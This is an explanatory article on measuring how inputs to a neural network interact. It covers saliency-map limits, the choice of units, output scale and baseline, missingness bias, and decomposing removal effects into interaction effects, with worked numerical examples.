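# How to separate what one input contributes to a neural network's output from how it combines with other inputs

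## What a saliency map leaves out: which inputs work together

In machine learning, an interaction between inputs is an effect on a model's output that several parts of the input have jointly and none of them has alone. In a network that rates film reviews, the word "good" raises the score, but may lower it when it comes right after "not". In Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, a stone can be worth a great deal because of another stone a few points away, and almost nothing without it. Most methods for explaining a neural network's output give each part of the input a single number for how much it mattered. Methods for measuring interactions aim to find which parts worked together and how strongly.

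### A network as a function

A trained neural network is a function that takes in numbers (pixel brightnesses, or ones and zeros that mark where the stones are on a Go board) and outputs one or more numbers. It is a chain of simpler functions called layers, each made up of many neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and adds a constant b, the bias. In most layers, it then replaces a negative result with zero. This step is called the ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output of such a neuron, ReLU(w·x + b), is its activation. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image and Go networks, the same small set of weights slides across the whole grid and produces a map of activations called a channel. Training sets the weights, and they are fixed by the time anyone tries to explain the network.

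Many networks end with a sigmoid or a softmax, which converts raw scores into probabilities. Analysts usually explain one of these raw scores, called the output score. Its gradient lists its slope for each input number, which is the rate at which the score changes when only that number changes slightly. Software computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers.

In a network of this kind, interactions between inputs come from the ReLU. Without it, a chain of weighted sums reduces to a single weighted sum, in which each input adds the same amount regardless of the others. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where each input is either 0 or 1. Its activation is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so changing one input from 0 to 1 raises the activation only if the other input is 1.

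*Explaining AlphaGo* (Ling, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examines these combinations one input unit at a time. An input unit is an element of the input that the analyst keeps or removes as a whole, such as a pixel, a word or a stone. (Much of the literature also uses "unit" for a neuron inside the network.) The paper studies the value network of a Go program built on the design of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught player. The network's output score rises with the estimated chance of winning. Ling, Ma and colleagues point out that a single input unit is usually not informative enough to contribute to the output independently, and has to combine with neighbours to activate neurons in the middle layers. So they pick a target unit, such as the stone a player has just placed, and ask which other units it combines with and how strong each combination is.

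### One score per input unit

The most common tool for explaining a single output is the saliency map, which gives each unit of one particular input an importance score. For images, researchers draw it as a heat map over the picture. The oldest method scores unit i by the size of the slope, |∂f/∂xᵢ|. In occlusion, a more direct method, the analyst replaces the unit with a baseline value, such as zero or a grey patch, and leaves everything else in place. The resulting drop in the output score is the unit's removal effect.

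The two recipes can differ widely, because a slope describes only very small changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, gives the example of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Setting x to zero lowers the output from about 0.993 to zero. But the curve has already flattened out at x = 1, which researchers call saturation, so the slope there is only about 0.034 and a gradient map would show the one input that matters as nearly irrelevant.

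Two later methods, LIME and SHAP, use many altered copies of the input. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on copies with some units masked, and reports the model's coefficients. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average a unit's effect over many sets of other units. Both methods again produce one number per unit.

Researchers have disputed for years whether these numbers can be trusted, even for their intended purpose. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some existing methods produced maps that depended on neither the model nor its training data. The best-known failure was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards part of the signal at each ReLU. Sarpong and Commey report that its maps looked much the same after the network's weights were replaced with random numbers. Plain gradients passed that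 test, so the finding counts against particular methods rather than saliency maps in general.

More recent papers also question how these methods are tested. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Loercher, 2024) notes that nobody knows the true map for an image, and that the substitute measures researchers use often rest on intuition too, which may make them unreliable. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, takes it as settled that looking at a map cannot establish whether it is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually drives the output. Tests that alter the high-scoring regions are better, but their results depend on the size of those regions, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the network's confidence in the class it predicted or in the correct one. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a proof that, without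 sufficient assumptions about the model, even a large positive score does not show that the feature matters to the prediction.

The methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey are not shocked by this, because methods with different baselines, or different notions of what it means to remove a unit, compute different quantities that need not match. That seems right, but it doesn't much help someone with two conflicting maps of the same scan.

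### Two functions with the same map

All of these doubts concern the individual scores. Suppose that the scores were perfect. The partners would still be missing, and four inputs are enough to show it. Take

f₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and f₂ = x₁x₃ + x₂x₄

at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), with baseline 0. In f₁, unit 1 works with unit 2. In f₂ it works with unit 3.

The slope of f₁ with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 1 here; the slope of f₂ with respect to x₁ is x₃, also 1. The same holds for the other three units, so the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1) for both functions. Both outputs are 2. Setting any single unit to zero destroys the one product that contains it and leaves the other, so the output falls to 1 and every removal effect is 1, again in both functions. The two saliency maps are identical, by gradient and by occlusion. The difference appears once the analyst removes two units together:

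| Units set to 0 | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 |
| any one | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0 |

Once unit 2 is removed, removing unit 1 doesn't lower f₁ any further, because their product is already zero, but it lowers f₂ by another 1. The effect of unit 1 depends on which other units are present (its context), and a map that measures each unit only with all the others present doesn't show that dependence.

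The example also works without products. The network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1), which has two hidden neurons, has the same gradient as f₁ at (1, 1, 1, 1) and the same outputs whenever the inputs are zeros and ones. Swapping x₂ and x₃ gives the counterpart of f₂.

Making the scores sum to the change in output does not distinguish the two functions either. The four removal effects add up to 4, twice the output, because occlusion counts each product in full for both of its factors. Some methods correct for this, such as Integrated Gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input so that the scores sum to the change in output. For the single product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that this method gives each input ½, and the Shapley value gives the same split. Applied to f₁ and f₂, both methods assign ½ to every unit in both functions,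 so the totals are correct but the maps are still identical.

The example is contrived, since different units in a real network would hardly ever have matching scores. But a map with unequal scores would not reveal the pairs either, and this leaves out a lot of information. A full-size Go board has 361 points and 64,980 pairs of points, not counting groups of three or more.

### What excites a neuron, and which concept it matches

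Other established methods look inside the network, at its neurons. Feature visualisation produces an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or output. In its basic form, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out, the analyst keeps the weights fixed and changes the image in small steps along the gradient of the neuron's activation a:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η is the step size. The procedure usually starts from random noise. For the output "feather" in an image classifier, something like feathers emerges. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, describe the division of labour this way: saliency methods are meant to explain the response to an individual sample, feature visualisation the general sensitivity of a neuron. There is no particular input in the result, and so no target unit whose partners one could look up.

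Visualisation would not separate f₁ from f₂ in any case. If each input lies between 0 and 1, both functions reach their maximum of 2 only at (1, 1, 1, 1), so their visualisations are the same. Geirhos and colleagues prove a far more general version of this. They show that knowing a function's highest and lowest values, and where they occur, does not guarantee a better prediction at other inputs than guessing the midpoint between those two values. This holds for black-box functions, and even for neural networks or monotonic functions. Better predictions can be guaranteed only for very restricted classes, such as straight-line functions of a single input. This is a worst-case result. It shows that for every function there is another that the visualisation cannot tell apart from it, but not how often trained networks are this hard to predict from their visualisations.

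Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that natural images of a class cause in Inception-V1, an image classifier, with those caused by the feature visualisation of the same class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the two were about as dissimilar as activations for natural images from different classes. They became more similar only in the last third. So the visualisation activates the right output, but largely by a different route through the network than real photographs do. The researchers also built small circuits of six neurons that make a network's visualisations show whatever its builder likes, which lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points (from 69.1% to 68.7%). This second result matters mainly to outside auditors, because a network's builder may have something to hide. The first is more worrying for ordinary use. Geirhos and colleagues recommend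 using feature visualisation to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) proposes a fix that ties the visualisation to a given natural image, and reports that the resulting images drive neurons through the same circuits as natural images. It addresses which part of an image activates a neuron and what is there, but not which parts of the image depend on each other.

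*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labels the channels of a convolutional network with the concepts they respond to. The researchers assembled a collection of images with detailed labels for nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each channel, they marked the image areas where its activation was in its own top 0.5% and compared them with the areas that carry a given label. They counted the channel as a detector for that concept if the overlap divided by the combined area exceeded 0.04. This threshold is generous, but they report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors and not the ranking of networks. In the last convolutional layer of one network, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. A channel that responds to something outside the collection scores poorly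 even if its pattern is clear.

In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One channel responded to aeroplanes, although no training label named them, and by itself it separated aeroplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% balanced accuracy. When the researchers switched channels off, the four that mattered most for "ski resort" matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without those four, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top twenty, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy over all scenes barely changed.

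Of the methods so far, this one comes closest to answering Ling and colleagues' question, because it removes several things together and measures the result. But it removes channels inside the network, not parts of a photograph, and it averages the result over many photographs. It can show that snow and mountain detectors matter for recognizing ski resorts in general, but not whether the patch of snow in the corner of one photograph counted only because of the chairlift beside it.

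### Two senses of "global"

Ling and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier methods, including LIME, SHAP, feature visualisation and network dissection, which they say interpret a network "from a global perspective". Most authors, however, call LIME and SHAP local. A local explanation usually concerns one input, while a global one concerns the model's behaviour over a whole body of data. Sarpong and Commey classify gradient saliency, occlusion, LIME and SHAP as local attribution methods. Their example of a global method is SAGE, which measures how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy across a data set.

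Ling and colleagues use the word to mean that these methods deal with the whole input at once. The contrast has some merit, because a saliency method spreads credit over all the units without singling out a target unit and looking for its partners. The two-function example shows how much this can leave out.

The label still misdescribes LIME and SHAP. Both explain a single prediction, and LIME's linear model is meant to be valid only near the input being explained, so they differ from methods that characterise a neuron over all inputs. The label also suggests that both methods ignore context, but SHAP does not. A Shapley value averages a unit's effect over many contexts, so interactions affect the score, but the averaging merges them into one number. Researchers have since extended the mathematics of both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients to score pairs of units. Ling and colleagues'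 method is also local in the usual sense, because it explains one board position, with one stone singled out.

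## Choosing the units, the output score and how a unit is removed

Measuring interactions between inputs requires first choosing what counts as one input unit, which output score to explain, and what replaces a removed unit. Each choice can change the size of an interaction, and even its sign, for the same network.

These three choices define a function v(S), the output score when the units in the set S keep their actual values and the baseline replaces all the others. If N is the set of all units, v(N) is the score for the original input, and v(∅) is the score when the baseline replaces every unit. The removal effect of a unit u is v(N) − v(N \ {u}). Its own effect is v({u}) − v(∅), the change in score when u is the only unit present. The interaction effect of units 1 and 2 is their joint effect minus both of their own effects: v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). It is positive if the two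 units add more to the score together than separately, and negative if they partly duplicate each other.

### Pixels, patches, words or stones

In an image, the units can be single pixels, square patches, or superpixels (irregular regions of similar colour). In a text, they can be words or tokens, the word fragments that language models split their input into. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) point out in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* that there is no theory for choosing between them. One analyst may treat "raining" as a single unit and another may split it into "rain" and "-ing", and the scores of the two pieces need not add up to the score of the whole word.

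Analysts usually group inputs to reduce computation. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. Dividing it into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 196 units and 19,110 pairs. Grouping also makes the units easier to interpret, since a single pixel means little to a person. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, write that large patches give a coarse map, while small ones show nothing recognisable. Instead of using a fixed grid, they slide one patch across the image in small steps. This works for a saliency map but is awkward for interactions, because the analyst cannot remove one of two overlapping patches while keeping the other whole.

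Grouping can also create an interaction or make one disappear. For example, we can group the units of f₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ from the previous section into two patches, at (1, 1, 1, 1) with baseline 0. If units 1 and 2 form one patch and units 3 and 4 form the other, either patch alone gives a score of 1 and both together give 2, so the interaction between the patches is 0. If units 1 and 3 form one patch and units 2 and 4 form the other, either patch alone gives 0 and both together still give 2, so the interaction is 2.

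In the first grouping, the products lie inside the patches and count as the patches' own effects. An analyst who wants to know how a network handles negation therefore has to keep "not" and "good" as separate units. An analyst who wants to know how one sentence of a review affects another can use whole sentences as units and doesn't need to separate out the negation inside each one.

### Logits or probabilities

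The raw score z before a final sigmoid is called the logit, and the corresponding probability is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose two units each add 2 to the logit, whether or not the other is present. If the logit is 0 with neither unit, it is 2 with only one and 4 with both, so the interaction in the logit is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.5, 0.881 and 0.982, so the interaction in the probability is 0.982 − 2 × 0.881 + 0.5, or about −0.280. It is negative because the sigmoid flattens out near 1, so the second unit added raises the probability less than the first.

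The sign depends on where the logit starts:

| Starting logit | Probability with neither unit | With one | With both | Interaction on the probability scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.280 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.280 |

On the logit scale the interaction is 0 in every row. Gu and Tresp mention another option, the base-2 logarithm of the probability, which measures effects in bits. On that scale the interaction in the last row is about −0.66.

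These numbers are all correct, but they suit different questions. The logit suits questions about how the network combines its inputs, because it excludes the nonlinearity of the final sigmoid. The probability suits questions about consequences, such as whether two findings on a scan together put a patient above a treatment threshold. When the probability is close to 0 or 1, it is a poor guide to how the network combines its inputs. For example, in a Go position that is almost won, most of the winner's stones will look redundant on the probability scale, however the network processes them.

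With more than two classes, a single raw logit also has a drawback, because adding the same constant to every class's logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A unit that raises every logit by 3 has an effect of 3 on the chosen logit but no effect on the prediction. Zheng and colleagues instead use log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class, so a shift common to all the logits cancels out. With two classes, this score is the difference between the two logits. With more, it includes the logarithm of a sum over the other classes, which can itself add a little interaction. The difference between two chosen logits avoids this, but it measures only how much the network favors one of those classes over the other.

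Moving to logits does not remove every flat region. Gu and Tresp give the example max(x₁, x₂, x₃) at (1, 1, 0). Removing any single unit leaves the score at 1, so every removal effect is zero, although units 1 and 2 both support the class. With baseline 0, each of these two units has an own effect of 1, and their interaction is −1. Gu and Tresp saw the same pattern in a photograph of two zebras. When they removed a head or part of a body, the probability of "zebra" changed by less than 0.01 in five well-known classifiers. In some of the networks, including Inception-V3 and ResNet, the score stayed flat after they removed the softmax, so the softmax can't be the whole cause there. Either zebra is enough for the network, and a negative interaction correctly records that.

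### What takes the removed unit's place

A network with a fixed number of inputs needs a value for each one. The simplest baseline is a fixed one: zero, black, the average pixel value, random noise or a blurred copy of the same region. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) find no clear justification for any of these. The argument for black, that inputs near zero are roughly neutral in a simple model, fails once the model has bias terms or the analyst blacks out only part of the image.

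The product f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) shows how much depends on the choice:

| Baseline for (x₁, x₂) | v(∅) | Own effect of unit 1 | Own effect of unit 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

In general, if both units have the baseline b, each own effect is b(1 − b) and the interaction is (1 − b)². The baseline in the row for (−1, −1) can occur in practice, because software often rescales pixel values before they reach the network, for instance to a range from −1 for black to 1 for white. On that scale zero is mid-grey, so setting pixels to zero and blacking them out are different baselines.

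With the baseline (1, 0), unit 1 already has its baseline value, so removing it changes nothing and it cannot interact with anything. The same happens to a dark patch of a brain scan when the baseline is black. Integrated Gradients splits the product evenly when the baseline is (0, 0), but Sarpong and Commey show that it gives all the credit to unit 2 when the baseline is (1, 0). They also report a finding by Sturmfels and colleagues that, for the same model and input, a zero baseline and a mean baseline can give most features scores of opposite sign. Sarpong and Commey don't consider this a defect as long as the analyst states the baseline. That seems fair for a table of medical measurements, where zero and the mean are both meaningful comparisons, but a comparison with a field of black squares is harder to interpret.

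An analyst can also average over many replacements from real data. In interventional (or marginal) removal, the kept units retain their values and the others come from randomly chosen examples:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditional removal draws the others only from examples that are compatible with the kept units:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) uses census records to illustrate the difference between interventional and conditional removal. Interventional removal may keep "never married" from one person's record and insert "husband" from another's, whereas conditional removal would not produce that combination.

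An analyst can physically remove some units from the input. Deleting a word is possible, although it moves all later words to new positions. Go stones are convenient to remove because each leaves an empty point, which is an ordinary input for the network. Removing a stone never takes an empty point away from its neighbours, so the position stays legal. It may still be very unlike any position that arises in play, such as one with thirty black stones and one white. Networks like AlphaGo Zero also take the previous few positions as input, so the analyst has to decide whether to remove the stone from those too. Empty points matter a great deal in Go, but they cannot be units under this scheme because they are already at their baseline.

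### The dispute over unrealistic inputs

All these forms of removal, with the partial exception of the conditional one, give the network inputs unlike those it was trained on. Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion of its predictions missingness bias, and tested for it in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, by blacking out patches of 16 × 16 pixels. As they removed more patches, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, and once a quarter of the image was gone, the predictions mostly had little to do with its content.

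The bias also affected explanations. The researchers computed LIME explanations with eight baseline colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, these patches agreed hardly more than those from random explanations. The researchers also removed the top-ranked patches to see how soon the prediction flipped. For ResNet-50, it flipped about as soon with random rankings as with LIME's.

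This problem probably affects interactions more than ordinary saliency maps. Occlusion removes only one of 196 patches, but computing an own effect requires v({u}), where every patch except one is black, and v(∅), where the whole image is black.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue against conditional removal because it can give credit to an input that the function ignores. Their example is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with data in which the two inputs are always equal, each being 0 or 1 half of the time. When we remove x₁ and keep x₂ = 1, conditional removal fills in x₁ = 1. This raises the average output from 1/2 to 1, so x₂ gets credit even though f ignores it. Janzing and colleagues treat the inputs as causes of the output within a technical system, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. They find an input's effect by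 setting its value and letting the other inputs vary as they usually do, which is interventional removal.

Their example becomes more telling next to the product x₁x₂, which gives the same output as x₁ on all of these data. At the input (1, 1), the results are:

| Function and type of removal | Own effect of unit 1 | Own effect of unit 2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, interventional | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
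| x₁x₂, interventional | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₁, conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x₁x₂, conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Interventional removal distinguishes the two functions, but only by evaluating them at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. Conditional removal uses only inputs that do occur, so it cannot distinguish the functions. It also assigns a function that depends on only one of its inputs an interaction of −0.5, which reflects the redundancy in the data.

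Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, regard conditional removal's insensitivity to behaviour outside the data as an advantage. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. Under interventional removal, the importance of sex fell to zero, while conditional removal gave similar explanations for both networks. An auditor who relied on the interventional figure would have cleared the new network even though its decisions had barely changed.

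Their second experiment used generated records with 20 features that normally agree, plus 1% outliers in which the first five features disagree with the rest, so the correct explanation was known. A detector identified the outliers perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if those five features received the five largest Shapley values. Interventional explanations failed this test about a quarter of the time with minimal noise and about two thirds of the time at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations had a far lower error rate. The interventional ones did worse because they splice records together, and splicing two normal records produces something that looks like an outlier.

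The experiments by Janzing and colleagues and by Frye and colleagues can't decide between the two definitions, because each set judges correctness by a standard based on one of them. In Janzing and colleagues' experiments, interventional removal comes closer to the correct scores. However, they use linear functions and define an input's correct score as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly what interventional Shapley values give for a linear function. Frye and colleagues define correctness by how the outliers arose in the data, which suits conditional removal.

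*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a drawback of both conditional and interventional removal. Conditional removal requires an additional model of how the inputs depend on one another, and interventional removal requires running the network on inputs outside its training distribution. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses the causal relations among the inputs and separates each input's direct contribution from its indirect one. This requires causal knowledge that an analyst may have for age and income but is unlikely to have for the patches of a photograph.

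Interventional removal seems better for finding which inputs a network combines, because an interaction measure should give zero for a function that uses only one input. For an audit of discrimination, Frye and colleagues' census example is a strong argument for conditional removal. Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional removal as the default for models of tabular data, with a discussion of the conditional version where the correlations are structural and meaningful.

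### Remedies for missingness bias

Masked inputs are unnatural whichever side is right, so other researchers have tried to make networks cope with them. Jain and colleagues recommend vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patch tokens. The analyst can remove a patch by dropping its token, without putting anything in its place. In their tests, a small vision transformer kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image removed, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Its LIME explanations no longer depended on a baseline colour, but only because dropping tokens doesn't require one. For ResNet-50, retraining on images with half the patches missing reduced the bias considerably. However, the explanation then describes the retrained network, so it is of limited use to someone who has to explain the original.

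A more recent proposal leaves the network's weights alone. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, start from a brain-scan classifier that changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant regions, with the tumour still in view. Their method, MCal, applies a linear correction to the logits z of masked inputs:

R(z) = Wz + b

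They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the network's prediction for the complete input. On medical images, text and tables, this reduced the shift in predicted classes, often more than retraining or changing the architecture did. Physical removal isn't automatically safe, because built-in support for missing values can make the bias worse, as they found for a tree-based model on two of the tabular data sets.

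MCal is fitted to match the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, which is a weakness because "healthy" would then be a sensible answer. Sridhar and colleagues also recommend a separate correction for each fraction of removed units. Separate corrections are reasonable for a saliency map, but an interaction compares scores with different numbers of units present. If the fitted constants for zero, one and two kept units are b₀, b₁ and b₂, the corrections alone add b₂ − 2b₁ + b₀ to the interaction of every pair. A single correction for all fractions avoids this. Because it is linear, it can mix the interactions of different classes' logits but cannot create an interaction when none of the logits has one. In either case, the result describes the network plus its correction.

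### What to state

A reader should be able to recompute v(S) for any S from the written account of an analysis. That requires:

- the units, how many there are, and the rule that produced them (patch size, tokeniser or superpixel algorithm), with a note on whether the analyst chose them before seeing results
- the output score, including the class and the scale, and whether a logit is raw or relative to other classes
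- the baseline as the numbers that actually enter the network after any rescaling or, for averaged removal, the data set, the number of samples, the type of removal and any model that fills in missing values
- any retraining or correction of the network
- the values of v(N) and v(∅).

Analysts often leave out v(∅), although computing it takes only one run of the network. If the network confidently classifies a fully masked photograph as "crossword puzzle", every own effect in the analysis is measured from that output. Repeating the main analysis with a second defensible baseline and reporting both results also helps.

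When two analyses of the same prediction conflict, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both used the same output score and units, then comparing the baselines and types of removal, and then estimating the sampling error in each. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement between the methods.

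## Splitting a unit's effect into its own part and its interactions

Once v(S) is settled, an analyst can work out how much of a unit's effect comes from the unit alone and how much comes from its combinations with other units. Three units are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an input consists of units a, b and c, with these invented output scores (ab is short for the set {a, b}):

| Units kept | none | a | b | c | ab | ac | bc | abc |
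|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The own effects of a, b and c are 1, 0 and 0. Their removal effects are 4 − 2 = 2, 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 − 5 = −1. The two measures differ for every unit, entirely because of interactions.

### Second differences

The basic measurement is the second difference. For two units i and j and a context S that contains neither of them, it is

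Δᵢⱼ(S) = v(S+i+j) − v(S+i) − v(S+j) + v(S)

where S+i means S with unit i added. Regrouped as [v(S+i+j) − v(S+j)] − [v(S+i) − v(S)], it is the effect of i when j is present minus the effect of i when j is absent. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, explain it with a face recogniser: if the presence of the nose raises the importance of the mouth by 0.1, the interaction between mouth and nose is 0.1. Swapping i and j gives the same number, so a second difference doesn't show which of the two units depends on the other.

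It does depend on the context. In the example, each pair has two possible contexts, because the third unit is either absent or present:

| Pair | Third unit absent | Third unit present |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 4 | 1 |
| a and c | 0 | −3 |
| b and c | 2 | −1 |

Without b, unit a adds 1 to the score whether or not c is present, so a and c do not interact. With b present, a adds 5 if c is absent and only 2 if c is present, so the second difference is −3. The interaction between b and c even changes sign depending on whether a is present. Removing units from the complete input measures the right-hand column, while adding units to the baseline measures the left-hand column. Both are correct, so anyone who reports a single number for a pair has to state which context they used. With n units, each pair has 2ⁿ⁻² contexts, and several well-known indices average over them.

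### Interaction effects

The interaction effect gives each set of units a single number, and the context-dependence then shows up as effects of larger sets. For a set S with |S| units, it is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L), summed over all subsets L of S

The sum includes the empty set and S itself. A term has a plus sign if L leaves out an even number of the units in S, and a minus sign if it leaves out an odd number. Game theorists know this quantity as the Harsanyi dividend, and mathematicians as the Möbius transform. For a single unit it is the own effect, v({u}) − v(∅). For a pair it is the second difference in the empty context, and for the three units together it is

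I(abc) = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(∅) = 4 − 5 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = −3

A pair's second difference also changes by this amount when the third unit is added to the context. In every row of the table above, the right-hand number is 3 lower than the left-hand one.

By hand, it is easier to work from small sets to large ones. The effect of a set is its output score minus the effects of all its smaller subsets:

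| Set | v | Sum of effects of smaller sets | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| ac | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bc | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| abc | 4 | 7 | −3 |

The −3 in the last row is the difference between the complete input's score of 4 and the 7 it would score if the effects of the single units and pairs simply added up. The network may have a pattern that needs all three units and lowers the score, or the contributions of ab and bc may overlap, but the −3 would be the same in either case.

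The second difference for a pair in any context T equals the pair's own interaction effect plus the effects of all sets made up of the pair and one or more units of T. This follows from a general rule that Gevaert and Saeys (2024) give in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. For a and c with b present, the second difference is I(ac) + I(abc) = 0 − 3 = −3.

### Why the exact sum is not evidence

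Adding up the interaction effects of all subsets of T, including I(∅) = v(∅), returns the output score for T exactly:

Σ I(S) over all subsets S of T = v(T)

To prove this, we replace each I(S) with its definition and count how often v(L) occurs for a fixed subset L of T. It occurs once for every S that contains L and is contained in T, with a plus sign if S has an even number of units more than L and a minus sign otherwise. If T has m more units than L, the signs add up to (1 − 1)ᵐ. This is 0 unless m = 0, which means L = T, so every term cancels except v(T). Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, also prove that no other assignment of effects to sets has this property. The working-upwards table shows why, since each effect is fixed once the effects of smaller sets are.

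Ren and colleagues call this property faithfulness, but it doesn't guarantee, as they claim, that the effects encode the same logic as the network. With n units there are 2ⁿ output scores and 2ⁿ interaction effects, and the formula only rewrites the first list as the second. It would work equally well for eight numbers from a dice roll. The effects in the example add up perfectly even though no network produced the scores. Ren and colleagues also observe that the reconstruction error is zero whatever baseline the analyst chooses, so a zero error can't show that the baseline was sensible.

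Reproducing a network's outputs exactly from interaction effects also doesn't show that the network has learned anything. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, measured these effects in untrained networks with random weights. They found effects mostly for sets of intermediate size, and by the same algebra, these effects reproduce the untrained network's outputs exactly.

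The claim that a few of the 2ⁿ effects are enough to approximate the output on every masked input could turn out to be false. Ren and colleagues reported in 2021 that 10 to 100 effects were enough for most of the networks they examined. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) lists three assumptions behind the corresponding theorem: the network's high-order derivatives are zero; it works well on masked inputs and becomes more confident as more of the input is visible; and masking does not reduce its confidence sharply. The second assumption fails for some networks, such as the ResNet-50 that Jain and colleagues tested with blacked-out patches.

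The alternating sum also has a practical drawback. It combines 2^|S| outputs, so small irregularities in them can accumulate, as Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) note in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*. If each output has an independent error of typical size ε, the interaction effect of a ten-unit set has an error of about 32ε, or 1,024ε in the worst case.

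### The removal effect in terms of interactions

The exact sum does have one very useful consequence. The score of the complete input, v(N), is the sum of all interaction effects. The score without the target unit, v(N \ {u}), is the sum of all interaction effects that do not involve u. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the effects of the sets that contain u:

removal effect of u = own effect of u + Σ I(S) over all sets S that contain u and at least one other unit

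The sum on the right is the contextual effect of u. In the example:

| Unit | Own effect | Interaction effects that contain it | Contextual effect | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | ab 4, ac 0, abc −3 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 0 | ab 4, bc 2, abc −3 | 3 | 3 |
| c | 0 | ac 0, bc 2, abc −3 | −1 | −1 |

Unit b does nothing alone, yet its removal costs more than that of any other unit, entirely because of its interactions.

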